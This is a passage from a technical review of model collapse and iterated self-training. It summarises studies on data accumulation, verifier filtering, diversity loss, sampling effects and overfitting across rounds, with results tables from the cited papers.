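Alemohammad and colleagues found a similar decline in generated faces in 2023. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, synthetic images accumulated alongside real ones in that experiment, and the distance between the generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off.

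*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the damage comes from adding synthetic data or from discarding the real data. The team trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The error on the original stories kept rising when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the data collected so far. More data alone did not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large but fully synthetic sets still got worse, though more slowly.

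The same paper explains this pattern with linear regression, where each refit adds error. If new data replaces old, every refit adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. If data accumulates, the i-th refit adds only about 1/i² as much as the first, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. If the dataset grows but is fully synthetic, the added error shrinks in proportion to 1/i, and the total still grows without limit, though very slowly.

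Accumulating data prevented only some of the loss in a test on pictures of faces. The models still generated both men and women but apparently stopped generating glasses and accessories.

Others replied that accumulation only delays collapse, according to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025). The dispute is partly over the meaning of "collapse", for which Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Alemohammad's team counted any increase in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only error that grows without limit, so the two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph of generated faces. Bounded error can still be harmful. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

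The newest reply, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026), gives an exact condition for convergence in the Gaussian case. All earlier data is kept, and each round adds a batch that mixes real and synthetic samples without labels. The condition depends on the product, in each round, of the real share of the new batch and the batch's share of all data so far. The fitted distribution converges to the true one exactly when the sum of these products over all rounds is infinite. Any fixed share of real data is enough, even 1 percent. With equal batches, the real share can shrink toward zero like 1/ln t, where t is the round, but not like 1/t. Convergence becomes very slow when most of each batch is synthetic.

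If no new real data ever arrives, the fit never converges to the true distribution, but it loses little variance. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the expected variance never falls by more than a fraction 2/n, where n is the initial number of real samples. With 100 real samples, the expected loss is at most 2 percent, however many rounds follow. Replacing the data with 100 new samples each round would instead halve the expected variance by round 69.

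These results matter for self-imitation because many of its versions, including ReST-EM, replace the data each round. A developer could instead accumulate data by keeping correct solutions from earlier rounds. A method found in round 1 would then stay in the data, although its share might shrink as new batches arrive. Adding human-written solutions would also supply methods that the model never sampled.

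### What a filter can and cannot prevent

A filter can stop errors from accumulating if it contains information that the model lacks. An answer checker, for example, compares solutions with the correct answer and removes the wrong ones before the next model trains on them. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that earlier research had found closed training loops in which the damage levels off, but none that kept every generation as good as the first without outside knowledge.

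In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own filtered images. After 40 rounds, it produced sharp digits comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real ones. Without the filter, the images degraded badly and lost their variety.

In a theoretical analysis of linear regression, the verifier has its own estimate of the true coefficients and accepts data points close to what that estimate predicts. Filtering helps at first because the verifier rejects points that sampling noise has pushed far off. In the long run, the retrained model converges to the verifier's estimate, and the verifier's tolerance affects only how fast this happens. If the estimate is slightly wrong, the early gains level off and may reverse.

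An answer checker tests only the final answer, so it can't protect variety among correct solutions. Suppose 90 percent of a model's correct solutions use one method and 10 percent use another. If ten correct solutions are drawn at random for training, the probability that none uses the second method is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Because the checker accepts both methods equally, it does not restore the original shares.

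Filtering also makes the sample smaller. On a problem that the model solves one time in ten, 32 attempts yield only about three correct solutions. If a tenth of the model's correct solutions use a particular method, each attempt has a 1 percent chance of producing one of them, and the chance of getting none in 32 attempts is again 72 percent.

If the 1 percent method is the only correct one, however, the filter discards every sample that doesn't use it. When the method appears among the 32 samples, it makes up all the training data for that problem. When it doesn't, the problem adds no training data that round, and the model's chance of finding the method next time changes only through what it learns from other problems.

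Chance can eliminate even the output that the filter favors most. In the earlier example of customer complaints, refunds started at 1 percent and would have taken over under exact filtering. If only 100 approved replies enter training, there is an 18 percent chance none of them offers a refund. If that happened, a model refitted exactly to those replies would never offer a refund again and would eventually settle on apologies with explanations, the next-best reply.

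Mixing reference data into each training set limits these losses. If half of every training set is fresh samples from p_0, a perfectly fitted model gives every output at least half its original probability, whatever the filter does to the other half. Ferbach and colleagues prove that training on such mixtures keeps the model's distance from the reference distribution bounded.

### Collapse in a larger language model

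Most of these experiments used small models, but *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose pretraining text is public. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens of general text, starting from an empty prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document, and then continued pretraining on that text.

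The team also tried one round of filtering on the smaller model. They generated three times as much text, sorted it by the perplexity the model assigned to it, and trained on the lowest, middle or highest third. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks and the perplexity on the original corpus.

| Training text for the 7-billion-parameter model | Rounds | Benchmark average | Perplexity |
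|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 59.9 | 11.04 |
| Unfiltered, empty prompt | 1 | 59.5 | 11.34 |
| Unfiltered, empty prompt | 3 | 58.6 | 11.84 |
| Unfiltered, 64-token prompts | 3 | 59.0 | 12.01 |
| Lowest-perplexity third | 1 | 59.8 | 11.43 |
| Middle third | 1 | 59.9 | 11.37 |
| Highest-perplexity third | 1 | 59.5 | 11.40 |

Nakamura and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they report degradation in every condition. The middle third matched the starting model's benchmark average, although its perplexity was worse, and the larger model's perplexity improved in one first-round test before worsening. Still, no condition raised the benchmark average, and after three rounds every model was worse on both measures. The losses were modest, between 0.9 and 2.2 points.

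Training on a billion tokens of real text with the same settings raised the smaller model's average to 60.6, so the settings did not cause the drop in scores. Loss of variety doesn't seem to be the main cause either. The generated text became more uniform over the rounds, but its diversity had no consistent relationship with benchmark scores. The text's quality fell sharply. When GPT-4o compared real passages with ones the smaller model wrote from an empty prompt, it preferred the real text 86 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent in the third.

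The study mainly shows errors accumulating, which a correctness check addresses. A perplexity filter adds no outside information, because it sorts text by the model's own probabilities. The study's results are therefore weak evidence about whether several rounds of training on checked solutions would make a model worse at mathematics.

The team concludes that successful self-improvement depends on outside intelligence that people build into the process. Zhang and colleagues' programming result complicates this, since their model improved without any correctness check. Their process still included human input, in the form of a set of programming problems and carefully chosen sampling settings, but the result shows that the outside information need not come from a filter.

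Task-specific rounds may also damage abilities that the filter doesn't test. A mathematics checker only removes wrong answers to mathematics problems. If a model's training on its own solutions damages its knowledge of history or its ability to write a letter, the checker will neither prevent nor detect the damage.

### Selecting for conflicting preferences

With a single reward, even exact filtering ends with only the highest-reward outputs. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, ask what happens when two groups with conflicting tastes do the selecting. They keep the K-choice model described earlier, but with probability q a member of the first group makes the choice, according to reward r_1, and otherwise a member of the second group does, according to r_2. For large K, the next model is

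p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · [ q · e^{r_1(x)} / Z_1 + (1 − q) · e^{r_2(x)} / Z_2 ],

where Z_1 and Z_2 are the current model's averages of e^{r_1} and e^{r_2}.

Dividing by Z_1 and Z_2 prevents collapse. If the first group's favorites become rare, Z_1 falls, and each remaining favorite gets a larger share of that group's choices. The group always selects a fraction q of the training set, so its favorites become more common again.

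This works only if the two groups' choices go into the same training set. If the groups instead took turns selecting whole rounds, the two factors would multiply, and after many rounds the model would concentrate on whatever has the highest combined reward.

Falahati and colleagues prove that the model keeps both groups' favorites under these conditions:

- The two sets of favorites don't overlap, and p_0 gives both some probability.
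- Every other output loses probability each round, by at least some fixed proportion.
- Each group likes the other group's favorites much less than its own, and neither group's share of the choices is too small relative to this "leakage."

If leakage is close to zero, the first group's favorites end up with a share close to q. For moderate leakage, suppose e^r is 10 for a group's own favorites and 1 for the other group's, which gives a leakage factor of 0.1. With q = 0.5, the theory then guarantees each side a share between 44 and 56 percent. At the same leakage, a group that makes only 5 percent of the choices has no guaranteed minimum share.

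The second condition fails when an output is a good compromise between the two groups. In the same example, both groups' average scores settle at 5.5. If an output scores 8 with both groups, its share would grow by about 45 percent per round while it is rare, and it would eventually replace both sets of favorites. Many people would welcome this, but the model would still have collapsed onto one kind of output.

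The paper also describes the limit as a bargain between the two groups. If a fraction α of outputs comes from the first group's favorites, that group's gain over getting none of its favorites is proportional to α, and the second group's gain is proportional to 1 − α. The weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains, maximizes α^q · (1 − α)^{1−q}, which gives α = q. Each group's influence is therefore proportional to how often it selects, whether or not that is fair.

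In experiments on small photographs, balanced preferences preserved much more variety than a single preference, but unequal ones did not. The entropy of the picture classes, which is zero when every picture belongs to one class, was 0.03 with one preference, 1.10 with two equally frequent ones, and 1.69 with five. When one of two preferences determined 30 percent of the choices, entropy was only 0.04, whereas a stable 70-to-30 split between two classes would give 0.61, so the pictures favored by the minority preference had nearly disappeared. The guarantee assumes many candidates per choice, unlimited samples and a perfect fit, none of which real training provides.

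Even when both groups' favorites survive, conflicting preferences preserve only the differences that the groups care about. If the first group likes all short answers equally, its choices keep short answers in the model, but the variety among them can still shrink by chance from round to round.

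## Measured loss of diversity across rounds

With a reliable answer checker, exact filtering would leave the relative probabilities of correct solutions unchanged, and sampling a finite number of outputs would lose only some of the rare ones. Most experiments on language models find that outputs grow more alike from round to round, but one found more variety for the first two rounds. The results differ partly because the teams counted different things.

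### What the measures count

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | How evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens | A choice between synonyms counts like a choice between methods |
| Distinct n-grams | Sequences of n words that are not repeats | Nonsense scores high |
| Embedding diversity | How far apart the texts lie when a second model turns each into a vector | Depends on what the second model registers |
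| Distinct equations or traces | Different equations, or different sequences of calculations | Works only for calculations |
| Slope of the pass@k curve | How many more problems the model solves with more attempts | Lucky guesses count |

Token entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over the probabilities p of each possible next token and averaged over all positions in a text. Suppose a 300-token solution contains one decision, an even choice between algebra and geometry, and every other token is certain. Its token entropy is ln 2 / 300 ≈ 0.002 nats. If a model always uses algebra but picks evenly between two synonyms in 100 places, the token entropy is 0.23 nats, a hundred times as much. Nicolicioiu and colleagues saw this measure fail in one of their comparisons on science questions, where the models with higher token entropy solved fewer questions in 16 attempts.

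Diversity measures based on word counts can stay high even when a model's text becomes incoherent. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight small language models on their own continuations of Wikipedia passages. Three of the models became incoherent within three generations, yet the share of unique four-word sequences in their output stayed high.

The pass@k curve is closest to what a developer cares about, but it doesn't distinguish a new method from a lucky guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses include at least one right answer 99 percent of the time.

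### Two causes besides small samples

A sampling temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution again in every round, as the earlier example of a 60-to-40 choice between two correct methods showed. If the model fits its training data perfectly each round, k rounds at temperature T change odds of r to r^(1/T^k). At T = 0.7, the 60-to-40 choice becomes about 77 to 23 after three rounds.

Temperature acts on individual tokens, so it can favor the less common method. Suppose 40 percent of solutions use algebra and always open with the same word, while 60 percent use geometry and open with either of two words, 30 percent each. After three rounds at T = 0.7, algebra's share grows to 54 percent, only because its opening word was the most likely single token.

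Many teams also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a cutoff, such as 95 percent, and never samples the rest. At that cutoff, if one token has a probability of 96 percent and an unusual method depends on another with 4 percent, the method disappears from the samples in the first round.

The other cause is uneven weighting. Real training sets often give some correct solutions more influence than others, for example when there is no limit on the number from easy problems. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) measured this imbalance in models that answer questions about images. The original questions were balanced across five levels of difficulty, but the easiest level made up 51.1 percent of the self-generated data and the hardest was nearly absent. The imbalance grew over the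 rounds, and the answers became shorter. Drawing more samples did not solve the problem, and after five rounds the model trained with 16 samples per question scored 0.39 points below the one trained with 4.

Removing duplicates shifts the weighting the other way, toward rarer solutions. If a model produces one correct solution to a problem 27 times and another 3 times, removing duplicates leaves one copy of each, and the rarer solution's share rises from 10 to 50 percent.

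### Accuracy rises while variety falls

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) provide the most detailed measurements over many rounds. They used three open models and four datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and MBPP (short Python programs). They first fine-tuned each model on the datasets' own training solutions to produce M_1. In each later round, they sampled 50 solutions per problem from the latest model (temperature 0.75, top-p 0.95), kept the correct ones and trained that model further on them.

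This table compares M_1's accuracy, in percent, with the best that self-imitation reached in any round.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.4 → 72.2 | 41.6 → 53.9 | 5.9 → 8.1 | 19.0 → 21.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.4 → 77.8 | 61.8 → 68.9 | 11.6 → 15.4 | 35.2 → 35.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4 → 78.1 | 66.4 → 69.1 | 15.3 → 18.7 | 44.2 → 44.8 |

Accuracy leveled off or slipped after four to five rounds. The team also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of solutions to raise the probability of the correct one relative to the incorrect one. Accuracy often peaked higher with DPO, whether used alone or alternated with self-imitation, but it still plateaued. *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model to rewrite formal proofs to be shorter or more modular, and its plateau came even earlier, with most of the gain in the first two or three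 rounds. The paper suggests that the model had by then learned the most common and useful rewriting patterns.

Wu and colleagues measured the diversity of Mistral 7B's outputs, using 50 per problem. Distinct n-grams, embedding diversity and the share of distinct equations all fell over the rounds, for all three training procedures and for both correct and incorrect outputs. Rising accuracy could explain some of the decline among correct outputs, because a larger set of correct solutions repeats more of its equations. But the share of distinct equations also fell among incorrect outputs, even though their number was shrinking, which should have raised it.

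They then asked whether the model had learned to solve harder problems. They collected the test problems that a later model got right and M_1 got wrong when each always chose its likeliest token, and let M_1 try each problem up to 64 times. With enough attempts, M_1 solved nearly all of them. The rounds had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce. (The CommonsenseQA part of this test is uninformative, since its questions have five options and 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Guessing is much less of a problem in mathematics and programming.)

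*Phantom Gains* (2026) supports this conclusion and adds a comparison with an outside teacher. Self-trained models reached between 0 and 2 of the problems that the starting model rarely or never solved, while models trained on the teacher's solutions reached between 8 and 11. With repeated sampling, the starting model could already solve every problem that self-trained models newly solved at the first attempt. However, the paper counts only nine of these 400 problems as informative, because most came from a group that excluded problems the starting model had never solved.

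To test whether the gains carried over to new material, Wu and colleagues also trained on GSM8K and tested on the algebra problems in MATH, which have five levels of difficulty. Self-imitation lowered accuracy on these problems, and so did alternating it with DPO. DPO alone raised overall accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels, which the team measured as the difference in accuracy divided by accuracy on the easiest level. They conclude that DPO improved on simple problems at the expense of complex ones, but this gap can widen even when accuracy improves on both levels. If accuracy rose from 40 to 50 percent on the easiest level and from 10 to 11 percent on the hardest, the gap would widen from 0.75 to 0.78. The team suggests that lost variety may explain the poor transfer, but they ran no experiment that held variety fixed to check.

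*DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) found a similar decline in diversity throughout six rounds of preference training on Mistral 7B. Diversity fell faster with 50 samples per question than with 10. Random loss from small samples would produce the opposite pattern, so another cause must have dominated. The cause may be that with 50 samples, more questions have both a correct and an incorrect answer to pair, so each round contains more training.

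*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du et al., 2025) reports a faster reversal. In its single-model baseline, three copies of a model debated each problem, a majority vote decided the accepted answer, and one model trained on the responses that agreed with it. Accuracy on competition mathematics peaked after one round and then dropped, and embedding diversity fell sharply. Lost diversity may not be the only cause of the drop in accuracy, because the vote can reinforce a popular wrong answer and the training set had only 500 problems.

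### Why one experiment found more variety

Havrilla and colleagues measured how varied the solutions of 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models were on two sets of grade-school word problems. They counted distinct texts and distinct traces (sequences of calculations). Both counts rose over the first two rounds. After that, trace diversity leveled off and in some cases dipped, while accuracy still improved slightly. After four rounds, every text from the larger model was new, but its trace diversity had peaked two rounds earlier, so the new texts were rewording the same calculations.

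In a separate run that began with supervised training on human solutions, the smaller model's pass@96 rose from 0.72 to 0.80. However, a model with half as much supervised training already scored 0.76, so about half of the gain may be recovery from too much supervised training.

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| Experiment | Starting model | Temperature | Training data in each round | Weights at the start of each round | Variety |
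|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, self-imitation | Fine-tuned on training solutions | 0.75 | Correct solutions from the latest model | Last model | Falls |
| Qin and colleagues, plain version | Fine-tuned on training solutions | 0.7 | Pairs of correct and incorrect solutions | Last model | Falls |
| Havrilla and colleagues | Pretrained, with two examples in the first prompt | 1.0 | Distinct correct solutions, earlier rounds included | Original | Rises, then levels off or dips |

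The models' starting point may matter most. Havrilla's pretrained models solved only 3 to 5 percent of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, so the early rounds taught them to write solutions at all. A model can easily become more varied while it is learning to do this. Wu and Qin began with models that had already learned the task from human solutions, a stage that Havrilla's models reached only after some rounds. The results conflict much less from that stage on.

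Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 avoids repeated sharpening, and removing duplicates gives rare solutions more weight. The second effect may be large, since Havrilla's supervised models produced on average only 2.9 to 3.7 distinct correct solutions per training problem in 96 samples. The experiments differ in all these respects at once, so they can't show how much each one contributes.

Liu and Han found another possible cause in the sampling software vLLM. It draws a random number for every possible token and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If a developer sets one random seed for a whole batch, every prompt gets the same random numbers at the same position in the text. Tokens with small random numbers are then chosen across thousands of unrelated texts. Training raises their probabilities, so if the next round reuses the seed, their ratios are even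 higher.

With one reused seed, the share of unique four-word sequences in the output of StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. A new shared seed in each generation kept it at 0.95, and a separate seed for each prompt kept it above 0.99. Reusing one seed also affected the model's weights. Even when sampled with separate seeds, the third-generation model still opened 46 percent of its texts with the phrase that had become dominant.

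Reused seeds probably don't explain the losses Wu and Qin measured, because the effect did not appear at a temperature of 0.7. But they could explain some reports of very fast collapse. Liu and Han examined published data from one earlier experiment with a 27-billion-parameter model and found repetition consistent with a shared seed.

### A teacher that favors common solutions

The training objective can also weight attempts unevenly. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher favors attempts that resemble the demonstration in its prompt. When the demonstrations come from the student's own correct attempts, most of them use the student's most common method, so training reinforces that method more than any other.

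To analyze this, Nicolicioiu and colleagues fix the teacher at the starting model p_0. For a given prompt, the student minimizes the average of KL(p‖p_0(·|d)) over demonstrations d, plus a penalty of β · KL(p‖p_0). The optimum is

p*(x) ∝ p_0(x) · exp( E_d[i(x; d)] / (1 + β) ), where i(x; d) = ln( p_0(x|d) / p_0(x) ).

The quantity i(x; d) measures how much seeing demonstration d raises the log probability of attempt x. It plays the role of the reward in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Two correct solutions therefore keep their relative probabilities only if the demonstrations raise their log probabilities equally on average.

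Suppose the model uses method A for 60 percent of its correct solutions and method B for 40 percent, and seeing a demonstration of either method multiplies the odds of that method by nine. Without a penalty, the odds of A over B rise from 1.5 to 1.5 · 9^(0.6 − 0.4) ≈ 2.3, a split of 70 to 30. A penalty with β = 1 reduces this to 65 to 35. If the updated model then serves as the teacher and generates the demonstrations, two more unpenalized rounds give splits of 85 to 15 and then 96 to 4. In this example, three rounds of self-distillation narrow the distribution much more than three rounds of sampling at T = 0.7.

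The team compared self-distillation with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same question. In one test, Qwen3-1.7B had to find a path through a graph to one of two targets. The paths ran through chains of related concepts, such as birds or fruits, and some correct paths were shorter and easier than others. The team measured variety directly by counting the different concepts that appeared in 64 attempts.

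The self-distilled model did well on its first attempt, even on larger graphs, but further attempts improved its results little. It also used the fewest concepts. It failed completely on a harder test set, where the chains leading to one of the targets were cut so that a model needed more than its usual routes. GRPO also produced fairly little variety, but adding a reward for using different concepts increased it significantly.

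On multiple-choice science questions, the averages over four subjects, in percent, were:

| Starting model | Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 73.4 | 78.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 69.1 | 75.5 |
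| Olmo 3 7B | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 68.7 | 75.3 |

The science results are weaker evidence than the graph results. A model that varies its choice among the answer options can score well on pass@16 without having learned more methods, so GRPO's advantage may partly reflect inconsistent guessing. Guessing is much less likely to produce a valid path through a graph.

The formula implies that balanced demonstrations would preserve diversity. In the example above, the split would stay at 60 to 40 if half of the demonstrations used each method. But when the team supplied demonstrations from other models, the students still used few concepts, however varied the demonstrations were, so the formula leaves out part of the cause. In the experiments, the teacher slowly followed the student, so any narrowing of the student also narrowed the teacher. The KL divergence that the student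 minimizes also penalizes it only slightly for dropping a method. The analysis does not cover teachers that see other information, such as an error message.

### Methods that preserve variety

Several teams have tested remedies over repeated rounds. Qin and colleagues changed how their loop chose its training data. They kept the solutions from all earlier rounds, removed extreme outliers, and then repeatedly added whichever remaining solution most increased the variety of the selection. With 50 samples per question, the results at each method's best round were:

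| Dataset | Method | Distinct n-grams, correct solutions | Solved at first attempt | Solved within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Plain | 0.309 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K | DIVE | 0.448 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| MATH | Plain | 0.612 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| MATH | DIVE | 0.692 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

The solutions became more varied with no loss of first-attempt accuracy. Other measures, including distinct sequences of equations, also showed more variety. But this variety did not help the model solve more problems in 50 attempts, either on GSM8K, where there was almost no room for improvement, or on MATH, where there was plenty.

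Keeping old solutions preserved more variety than drawing more new ones. By the sixth round, the stored pool held 60 samples per question. A version that drew 60 new samples in that round, and 210 in total, ended with less variety, apparently because later models no longer produced some of the earlier solutions. In the plain loop, variety among correct solutions fell by 43.8 percent on the easiest questions and by 19.7 percent on the hardest.

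Another approach is to spread diversity across several models. Subramaniam and colleagues trained three models to propose answers and three to criticize them, each on its own outputs. Over five rounds, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 58.8 to 66.0 percent with Phi-3 and from 22.5 to 28.2 percent with Mistral, and embedding diversity held steady. This method requires training and running six models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) divides a fixed amount of generated text among several small models. A single model did best for the first two or three rounds, but over ten rounds, a group of four had the lowest average perplexity. The best number of models increased with the number of rounds.

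*R-Diverse* (2026) adds variety to self-play, in which one model writes questions and another learns to answer them. Over five rounds, the answering model's pass rate on the first round's questions rose from 47.5 to 60.5 percent.

Two methods from September 2026 produced larger gains on hard problems, but in a single round. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, had a 4-billion-parameter model list different approaches to a programming problem. They then had it solve the problem with each approach as a hidden instruction, and trained it on the solutions without the instruction. They tested the trained model on problems from two other benchmarks that the original model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts.

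| Training data | Pass@8 on hard problems |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.9% |
| Correct solutions from 4 ordinary samples per problem | 1.1% |
| Correct solutions from 64 ordinary samples per problem | 1.8% |
| Correct solutions from 4 listed approaches per problem | 7.6% |
| Incorrect solutions from 4 listed approaches per problem | 5.4% |

Varied but wrong solutions helped more than correct but ordinary ones. A correctness filter can only select from the solutions that are sampled, and on these problems ordinary sampling rarely produced a useful approach.

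*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) used no filter. The model wrote five solutions to each programming problem in sequence, with its earlier attempts in the prompt and a request for something different. It then trained on each solution as if it had written that solution independently. Pass@100 rose by 10.8 to 12.5 points on three benchmarks. Training on five independently sampled solutions changed pass@100 by −3.4 to +1.8 points.

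The team also compared the structure of programs that passed the tests, by counting the edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into another's. On one benchmark, the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.072 to 0.264. Raising the original model's sampling temperature produced some of the same gain in pass@100, but the distance reached only 0.175 at the best setting. At still higher temperatures, the output broke down.

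The method works best on models whose outputs are already very similar, and it reduced pass@100 for some models that started out more varied. It also lowers first-attempt accuracy, by 2 points on two of the benchmarks and by 6 on the third, a set of data-science problems. Fithian and colleagues note that a single cycle does not show whether the method remains stable when repeated. Without a filter to remove wrong solutions, first-attempt accuracy could fall further with each round.

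## Overfitting to the training problems after a few rounds

A model overfits when its accuracy keeps improving on its training problems but stalls or falls on other problems. Overfitting and loss of variety can each happen without the other. A model that settles on one general method for a class of equations has lost variety but can still solve new equations. A model that memorizes ten different solutions to each training problem produces varied solutions to those problems but may have learned nothing else.

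A developer needs held-out problems, which the model never trains on, to distinguish overfitting from lost variety. Overfitting widens the gap between training and held-out accuracy, while lost variety flattens the pass@k curve at large k.

### How memorized solutions return to the training data

Developers usually reuse one fixed set of problems in every round. From the second round on, the model attempts problems whose solutions it has already trained on, so some of its correct answers come from memory. The checker passes these answers, and they enter the next training set. Restarting from the original weights doesn't prevent this, because the new training set still contains the memorized solutions.

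Easy problems supply most of the training data. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at each problem. A problem it solves 90 percent of the time yields about 29 correct solutions, one it solves 10 percent of the time yields about 3, and one it solves 1 percent of the time usually yields none. Keeping at most ten solutions per problem reduces the ratio between the first two from about 9:1 to about 3:1, but problems with no correct solutions still contribute nothing. Singh and colleagues obtained correct solutions for only about 5,000 of their 7,500 mathematics problems, so about a third were missing from the training data.

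Some correct solutions to hard problems are lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions, and their reasoning doesn't support the answer. The model can fit such an example only by memorizing the question or by learning a bad argument that will fail on other problems.

### What happened to ReST-EM

Singh and colleagues tracked training and test accuracy across rounds of ReST-EM, using the large PaLM 2-L model for competition mathematics (MATH) and the smaller PaLM 2-S* for introductory programming (APPS). Training accuracy rose by about the same amount each round, but test accuracy on MATH improved only a little after the first round, and test accuracy on APPS fell in the second. Accuracy on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, also fell in the second round.

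The team suspects that overfitting caused the drop on APPS, since APPS has less than a third as many training problems as MATH. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in model and subject. The team varied the number of problems only on MATH, and only for a single round. Training on 1,000 problems already gave significant gains, and 4,000 did slightly worse than 2,000, which the team said might be due to variation between training runs. They lacked the resources to repeat the runs, so chance may also explain part of the drop on APPS.

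PaLM 2-L still improved more on MATH from additional rounds than from extra samples in a single round. One round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3 percent, compared with 41.0 percent after two ordinary rounds and 41.9 percent after three.

The trained PaLM 2-L also had a higher pass@k than the original model at every k tested, and its lead was usually largest at k = 1. With majority voting over 64 answers to each MATH question, the trained model scored 48.8 percent and the original 44.0 percent. The gap between training and test accuracy on MATH therefore opened without the drop in pass@k that a severe loss of variety would cause.

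Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose over the rounds, and the team saw no major decline on any of the 23 difficult reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. The largest gains on MATH came on questions that the original model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time, so the benefits extended beyond easy problems.

### Restarting or continuing

ReST-EM fine-tunes the original model in every round to limit overfitting to the task. The team compared this with fine-tuning the previous round's model, using PaLM 2-S*. The two methods did about equally well on APPS, but fine-tuning the original model each time did substantially better on HumanEval.

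Salemi, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with Gemma 2B on writing tasks, such as completing a user's emails, in *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation*. After one round, a model that started from a fine-tuned checkpoint had an average score 96 percent as high as one that started from the base model. This is weaker evidence about repeated self-imitation, because the checkpoint had trained on reasoning written by a larger model rather than on its own filtered outputs.

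With restarts, average scores in Salemi and colleagues' experiments rose over three rounds, so a decline does not always come that early. As they increased the number of outputs sampled per prompt from 8 to 128, the average score after one round first rose and then fell.

### Five rounds on medical questions

*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-imitation works for models that write long reasoning before they answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models first trained on 1,000 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. They then generated solutions to about 8,300 more questions with known answers, ten per question for ReST-EM and one for STaR. Each round of training restarted from the base model and included the original 1,000 examples.

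Easy questions again dominated the data, and even the 7-billion-parameter model found no correct solution for more than 500 questions. The team's remedy, called HSIR, reuses failed attempts. It searches each one for the first step that states the correct answer, cuts the reasoning there, and has the model write a final answer five times. Correct completions join the training data, up to ten solutions per question. A second filter removes solutions with repetitive reasoning. This table gives accuracy on MedQA, in percent:

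| Model | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | STaR | 38.1 | 36.0 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ReST-EM | 38.1 | 41.6 | 42.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | HSIR | 38.1 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | STaR | 62.5 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ReST-EM | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HSIR | 62.5 | 67.3 | 67.9 | 68.7 |

The team then extended training of the smallest model to five rounds. STaR and ReST-EM improved and then declined, while HSIR kept improving by smaller and smaller amounts. Both older methods were still gaining in round 3, so they probably declined in the last two rounds.

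Zhong and colleagues say the decline may be due to overfitting on easy samples. They extended training for only one model on one benchmark. The benchmark has 1,273 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a small decline could be chance. HSIR's steadier progress doesn't show what caused the decline either, because HSIR both rebalances the data and removes repetitive reasoning. The team tested these two changes separately for only one round. On MedQA, rebalancing the data by recycling failed attempts raised the smallest model's accuracy to 44.5 percent, from 41.6 percent with ReST-EM, and the repetition filter alone raised it to 42.7 percent. On grade-school mathematics, the repetition filter helped more.

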